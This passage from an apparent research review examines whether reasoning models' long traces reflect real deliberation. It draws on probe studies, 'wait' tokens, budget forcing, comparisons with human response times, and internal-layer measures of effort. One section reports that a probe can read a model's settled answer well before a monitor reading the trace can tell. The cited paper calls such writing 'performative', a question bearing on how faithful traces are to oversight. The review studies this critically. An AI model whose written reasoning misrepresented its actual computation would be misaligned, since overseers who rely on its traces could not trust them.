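These results don't show that reasoning is unnecessary, because fresh attempts include reasoning too. On the newer set of problems, excluding those Ministral could solve almost at once, its fresh attempts solved none with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192. Ministral needed thousands of tokens of reasoning, but they didn't have to come from the original trace. Gemma's rate stayed at 10% to 12% at every budget. Larger models may behave differently, particularly on problems where a useful partial result is hard to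 find again.

### Answers that the model has not yet written

Unlike forced answering, a probe can predict the model's final answer without interrupting it, by reading its internal activations. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used both methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. They also had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and report which answer, if any, the text had indicated. If the probe can predict the final answer long before Gemini can identify it from the text, the model is writing as though the question were open when its answer is largely settled. The paper calls such text "performative".

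They measured how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace and took the difference. A difference near zero means that the answer became readable in the text about as fast as it did inside the model. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, many of which need only recall.

| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
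| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between the tests is very sharp for R1. On MMLU its answer was often readable from the start, while on GPQA-Diamond it emerged as the model wrote. For GPT-OSS, the gap on GPQA-Diamond is still about half the gap on MMLU. Even for R1, the probe remained somewhat ahead of the monitor on GPQA-Diamond. The measure compares rates, so R1's 0.012 there does not mean that the text was fully up to date.

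When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe predicted R1's final answer with over 90% confidence throughout. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its prediction changed at step 38, when R1 began discussing the difference between the versions.

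The answer to an easy question may depend very little on the trace. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. What counts as easy depends on the model. For the smallest R1-distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy on MMLU started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

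"Performative" is a loaded word for this, because an answer that is readable early may still change, and checking it is a reasonable use of tokens when using more of them has no downside. The study does show that the model can have an answer well before a reader of the trace can tell.

### Do changes of direction reflect real uncertainty?

Boppana and colleagues argue that backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations are mostly genuine. They write in their abstract that these turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but the difference in R1's MMLU traces was only about twofold. Turns occurred at a rate of 0.020 per step in traces where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, and 0.045 per step in the rest. The confident group made up 215 of the 522 traces, so if traces in both groups were equally long, it would contain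 nearly a quarter of all the turns.

Another difficulty is that the confident traces probably come from easier questions, which may call for fewer turns regardless of what is happening inside the model. Bulut found a similar confound in a probe that read a model's activations after four tokens to predict whether an attempt would succeed. The probe scored 0.849, where 0.5 is chance, but when Bulut compared attempts at the same problem, the score fell to 0.496, because its predictions had depended on how hard the problem was. This result does not carry over directly to Boppana's probes, which predict which option the model will choose, but comparing confident and unconfident traces on the same question would be a fairer test of the claim about turns.

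The timing of reconsiderations is too inconsistent to treat a written change of mind as a record of an internal one, although individual cases like the Python question look convincing. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction, but this was not true on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts, and the results changed substantially with the size of the window.

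### A "wait" that the model writes itself

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 just before it wrote "wait". They broke these activations down into 32,768 features, or recurring patterns, and picked out the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. Then they strengthened or weakened these features as the model wrote.

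On a problem about finding three primes that add up to 100, strengthening one feature made the model go back to the beginning, another made it repeat "I don't know", and a third made it recall irrelevant news. Adjusting some features in one direction made the model wrap up, while adjusting them in the other made it keep trying. The state just before "wait" therefore seems to carry information about what kind of reasoning comes next, but these demonstrations come from a single prompt. On 100 MATH500 problems, strengthening any of four features lengthened the responses by 21% to 45%. Accuracy stayed close to its original 81% for three of them and fell to 61% for the fourth.

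A model writes "wait" itself when the preceding text has made the word likely, whereas experimenters insert it where the model was about to stop. Troitskii and colleagues found that some of the features that lowered the probability of "wait" were most active at the end of a line of reasoning or on a final answer, which is where experimenters insert the word. The two kinds of "wait" therefore usually follow different internal states, even though they look the same in the text. Evidence that a model's own "wait" reflects real uncertainty does not show that inserting the word creates uncertainty. Nor do the poor results from inserting "wait" show that the word is meaningless when the model writes it.

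Even the "wait"s that a model writes itself vary in how much they help. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability of the correct answer through each trace and found that it often rose in one sudden jump. The paper compared a 32B model distilled from about 800,000 examples with s1.1-32B, a successor to s1-32B trained on about 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote about one and a half times as many "wait"s as the other model, but each was only about a quarter as likely to precede a large rise in probability. It seems to have learned to write "wait" without learning as well when the word is useful.

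Hwang and colleagues suggest that budget forcing works by adding "Wait"s until their number passes some internal threshold and the model abruptly reaches the answer. Their evidence is correlational, and they did not test this explanation by adding or removing individual "wait"s. The explanation also fits poorly with Zeng and colleagues' finding that any benefit ran out after about ten rounds.

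## Does a longer trace mean that the model deliberated more?

A longer trace often means that the problem was harder. But when one model attempts the same problem several times, its longer attempts are more often wrong. People easily confuse these two patterns, and neither shows whether the model deliberated more, in the sense that its answer depended on the extra text.

### Harder problems and worse attempts

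Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that harder problems need longer traces when they chose training questions for s1-32B. But when they tested the model, its accuracy tended to fall as they allowed longer traces. For each AIME24 problem, they sampled traces until one fell below a set limit. The limits ran from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens, and meeting the tightest one took 655 tries per problem on average. Accuracy peaked at 40%.

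Cutting traces off gives the opposite result, with accuracy rising as the token limit increases, because it interrupts the model's reasoning, whereas rejection sampling only changes which traces count. Muennighoff and colleagues examined a problem that the model got right under a 4,000-token limit and wrong under an 8,000-token limit. The shorter trace went straight to the right approach, while the longer one backtracked a lot. They suggest that short traces tend to be the ones that started well, while early mistakes lead to backtracking, which makes traces longer. If so, early mistakes cause both the extra length and the wrong answers. Continuing might even be the best thing to do after a bad start, though it often fails.

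In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) found both patterns in the same data: traces were longer on harder problems, and wrong traces were longer than correct ones. They sampled 20 answers per question from each of four large reasoning models. For a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, correct traces averaged 4,900 tokens on the easiest third of the competition problems and 14,400 on the hardest third. Wrong traces averaged 13,700 tokens on the easiest third and 15,800 on the hardest.

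A 49B Llama-Nemotron model scored 63.4% on competition mathematics when its shortest trace for each question was picked, and 28.9% when its longest was. The full-size R1 scored 83.3% with its shortest traces, 58.9% with its longest and 78.2% with traces picked at random. R1's longest traces were therefore much less accurate than average, while its shortest were only a little more accurate. On the hardest third of GPQA Diamond, however, wrong traces were not longer than right ones.

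A count of words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively" gives some support to the wrong-start explanation. On competition mathematics, the distilled model's correct traces contained an average of 95 such words, compared with 352 in its wrong traces. Among traces of similar length, the correct ones still usually had fewer. The count is a crude measure of backtracking, because "but" has many other uses.

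A small invented example shows how both patterns can hold at once. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two problems:

| Invented problem | Right attempts | Wrong attempts | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8, of 2,000 tokens each | 2, of 5,000 tokens each | 2,600 tokens |
| Hard | 2, of 8,000 tokens each | 8, of 12,000 tokens each | 11,200 tokens |

Traces are longer on the hard problem, and on each problem the wrong attempts are longer than the right ones. If we pool all 20 attempts, the right ones average 3,200 tokens and the wrong ones 10,600, a gap about twice as large as on either problem alone. If we instead swap the lengths within each problem, so that the right attempts are longer, the pooled wrong attempts are still longer, at 6,800 tokens against 6,400, because most of them are attempts at the hard problem. A study that pools attempts across problems can therefore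 misjudge the size of the effect and even its direction.

### Traces and human response times

The best evidence that length reflects effort comes from comparing models with people. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, November 2025), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues compared the length of R1's traces with the time people spent on the same problems, in seven kinds of reasoning task. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the study's main results as a mean correlation of 0.57 within tasks and 0.97 across them, where 1 would be a perfect match. Within a typical task, trace length therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in human times (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The 0.97 correlation is based on only seven task averages.

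R1's training rewarded correct answers and did not reward human-like timing. If its trace lengths were arbitrary padding, there would be no obvious reason for them to match human times. However, this evidence only compares different problems with each other.

Three letters to PNAS in 2026 objected, and de Varda and colleagues answered each of them. Hu and Wang summarise the exchange.

Vankov and colleagues argued that trace length may reflect learned verbosity. They found that changing the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B had almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also pointed to long traces for questions like "2 + 2 = ?". De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length increases with known sources of difficulty. A trace for a trivial sum can be longer than necessary and still be shorter than the traces for harder sums. This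 is a fair defence of the correlation between length and difficulty, but it doesn't show that the model needed the extra tokens.

Hu objected that a trace may be scaffolding, meaning text that shapes what the model writes next without describing the underlying computation. The reply was that a trace's length can track how much thinking a problem requires even if the trace isn't faithful, just as people's response times are informative even though their spoken accounts of their reasoning can be unreliable. The reply seems right, because how long a computation takes and whether the text describes it truthfully are separate questions.

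Dujmović used an analogy between a bird and a car to argue that similar behaviour does not show similar mechanisms. De Varda and colleagues largely accepted this. They placed the similarity in what a problem demands from a sensible solver rather than in the steps the solver takes.

### Does the match survive a change of effort?

To test whether the match with human times depends on the effort setting, Hu and Wang ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six of the tasks. The correlation was positive and significant for both models on every task at every setting, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91, and the average correlation hardly changed between settings.

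This result is weaker than it sounds because the setting barely changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, the ratio of high-effort to low-effort length was about 1. If the lengths stay the same, their correlation with human times has to stay the same too. Hu and Wang say in their methods section that a failed manipulation would make the result uninformative, but they later treat the small change as a finding. They conclude that the setting acts as a ceiling on length and that training has already fixed how the model distributes its tokens across problems. That may be true of these tasks, but the setting has a much larger effect in Zhao and colleagues' results for o4-mini.

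The statistical test was also inconclusive. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and a value below 1/3 conventionally counts as moderate evidence for no effect. Hu and Wang's three values were 0.41, 0.43 and 0.42, from only 12 pairs of model and task.

Their arithmetic results are more persuasive. They compared easier and harder problems in four ways: addition versus subtraction, no carrying versus carrying, two numbers versus three, and one digit versus two. Across two formats (digits and words), two models and three effort settings, the models used more tokens on the harder problems in 47 of 48 comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent, because the three effort settings gave nearly the same traces, but the harder problems took more tokens in all 16 comparisons at low effort.

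Some of these differences could arise because a sum with more numbers takes more text to write out. Carrying is a better test, since it adds work without adding numbers to the question. People were significantly slower on sums with carrying when the sums were in digits, but not when they were in words. The smaller model's token counts did not follow this pattern, but GPT-OSS-120B's did, which a general habit of wordiness would not easily produce.

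The match is much weaker in distilled models. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which the average correlation with human times was 0.64 for models trained by reinforcement learning and 0.34 for models trained on those models' traces. This matters for budget forcing because s1-32B is a distilled model. If it resembles the models in that work, the length of its traces is a poorer guide to how hard it found the problem, even though the traces look like those of a reasoning model. Hwang and colleagues found that s1-32B's successor wrote "wait" many times to little effect, which is consistent with this.

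### How people and models fail

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data from de Varda and colleagues, making the two comparisons separately. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles solved by editing grids, the models tended to produce longer traces on the puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But on any given puzzle, people spent about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, while the models' traces were about 26% longer on failed attempts than on successful ones.

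People seem to fail partly by giving up. Among wrong human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. The models more often kept writing, and their failed traces contained more words like "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of the same length. A correlation calculated across problems does not show this difference between people and models.

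Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang compares different models on the same puzzle. For mathematics, Hassid and colleagues' repeated samples allow comparisons within a single model on the same problem. The pattern is also not universal. On a set of relational problems, the models' successful traces were longer than their unsuccessful ones when Wang analysed the models alone, but shorter when Wang analysed them jointly with people. Each model made only five to eight errors on these problems, too few to settle which result is right.

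### Two tests from autumn 2026

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) extends the comparison with people to a task where a problem's form gives no clue to its difficulty. Arthur asked 120 people to choose the better of two explanations for a short story's beginning and end. A model might have learned that certain forms of logical argument are hard and write more when it meets one, but these stories have no such cue.

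Longer items took people longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of item length. Token counts still correlated with human times in all seven reasoning models, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.55. The correlation was 0.20 in DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model told to think step by step, and 0.33 in R1, but this difference was not statistically significant. Part of the correlation may therefore come from ordinary language modelling rather than from training to reason.

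Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, mostly found no significant correlation between models' token counts and people's response times. Italian speakers and models judged which of two options was closer in meaning to a given word, where either the word or the options were invented. Only one of the eight correlations was significant, at 0.28 for o4-mini. Even if there were no true correlations, eight independent tests would give at least one significant result about a third of the time.

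This is weak evidence against the match. Each experiment had only 50 items, and with so few, a true correlation of 0.3 would go undetected more than 40% of the time. The task also depends on what an unfamiliar string of letters suggests to a native speaker, and writing a longer trace may do little to help a model work that out.

### Length as distance from the training data

Perhaps traces get longer when a problem is unfamiliar, whether or not it is hard. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Performative Thinking?* using mazes. They could measure a maze's difficulty exactly by counting the operations needed to solve it with A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path. A* repeatedly explores the position with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance remaining.

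Researchers trained a small model of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, all from one maze-generating algorithm, each paired with a record of the A* algorithm's search for a path. On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its traces roughly followed the length of A*'s. On one structurally different kind of maze, that relationship disappeared. The model solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, which should be trivial, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

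Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem lies from the training data rather than how much computation it requires. This is convincing for their model and a serious concern for larger ones. Hard problems are probably rarer in training data, and people are also slower on unfamiliar problems, so familiarity could explain some of the correlation between trace length and the time people take.

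This conclusion may not fully apply to large reasoning models. The maze model learned only to imitate search records and was never rewarded for reaching the goal. Its endless traces on empty grids may reflect how it breaks down more than how it spends effort when it works. Palod and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer and does not act on the trace directly. But it does affect the trace indirectly, which is how DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces grew longer during training. This gives a large reasoning model a way to learn how much text a problem needs, which the maze model never had, though it may not learn this well.

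The correlation falls after distillation, which fits this reading because distilled models also learn by imitation. The carrying result fits too, because sums with and without carrying are probably about equally familiar. A better test would give large models some problems that are easy but unfamiliar and others that are hard but familiar. None of the studies comparing models with people did this.

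### Measuring effort inside the network

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, propose measuring effort by what happens inside the model as it produces each token. A model processes its input through a stack of layers, and only the last layer's output determines the next token, but researchers can read an early prediction from any layer. For a common word like "and", the prediction often settles in the early layers. For the result after an equals sign, it may keep changing until near the last layer.

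Let L be the number of layers, pₗ the prediction read from layer l, and D(pₗ, p_L) a measure of how far that prediction is from the final one, which is zero when they are identical. The settling layer of a token is

c = the first l for which D(pₗ, p_L) ≤ 0.5.

A "deep-thinking token" is one with c ≥ 0.85L, which in a 36-layer model means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response.

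Chen, Peng and colleagues tested eight model variants on four benchmarks. They sorted responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio, and separately by token count, then correlated each measure with accuracy across the groups. The average correlation was 0.687 for the ratio and −0.594 for token count. The ratio correlated negatively with accuracy in only two of the 32 settings. Token count correlated positively in three, all with GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, where a little more text may still have been useful.

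The advantage is smaller than it looks. Simply preferring shorter responses would score +0.594, and an existing measure of the model's confidence scored 0.605. As the paper describes them, the groups also mix responses to different problems, so differences in difficulty could produce much of the correlation, as in the invented example above.

A second experiment avoids this problem by choosing among 48 responses to the same question. Voting among the half with the highest ratios gave GPT-OSS-120B a score of 94.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 92.7% for voting among all 48 and 87.3% for voting among the shortest half. Chen, Peng and colleagues computed the ratio from only the first 50 tokens, and using the whole response did no better. This suggests that the ratio reflects whether an attempt has started well, which is close to Muennighoff and colleagues' explanation of why short traces do better.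 The ratio is very unlikely to measure how much work the model did over the thousands of tokens that followed.

The ratio is also a proportion, so a longer response can have a lower ratio but more deep-thinking tokens. For example, a 10,000-token response with a ratio of 15% contains 1,500 of them, while a 4,000-token response with a ratio of 20% contains 800. Which response involved more effort depends on whether effort means the total or the proportion. Under either definition, late settling shows only that a prediction changed in the last layers, not that the final answer depended on the change.

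### Who is claiming what

Several of these positions are compatible, because they concern different claims about extra tokens:

| Position | Extra tokens raise accuracy | The answer depends on computation during the trace | The text truthfully describes that computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Varda and colleagues | Assert a link | Treat length as a measure of its cost | Say their case does not need this |
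| Vankov and colleagues | Mostly deny it for the effort setting | Doubt that length shows it | Not their main concern |
| Hu | Not the main concern | Compatible with scaffolding | Denies that we can assume it |
| Dujmović | Not at issue | Not at issue; denies that models and people must share a mechanism | Not at issue |
| Palod and colleagues | Accept that training with traces helps | Deny that length measures it | Warn against assuming it |
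| Hassid and colleagues | Deny it for longer attempts at the same problem | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chen, Peng and colleagues | Deny that length is a reliable guide | Look for it in the layers, without testing dependence | Not at issue |

Hu's description of the trace as scaffolding is less sceptical than it sounds. Like the whiteboard in Levy and colleagues' analogy, the trace may be necessary for the answer even if it isn't a truthful account of how the model reached it.

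Wang proposes testing the value of extra computation more directly by giving the same model the same problem many times, with randomly assigned token budgets, and measuring its accuracy at each budget. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, the extra computation helps on average, even though many of the longest attempts still fail. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the additional text does little to improve the answer.
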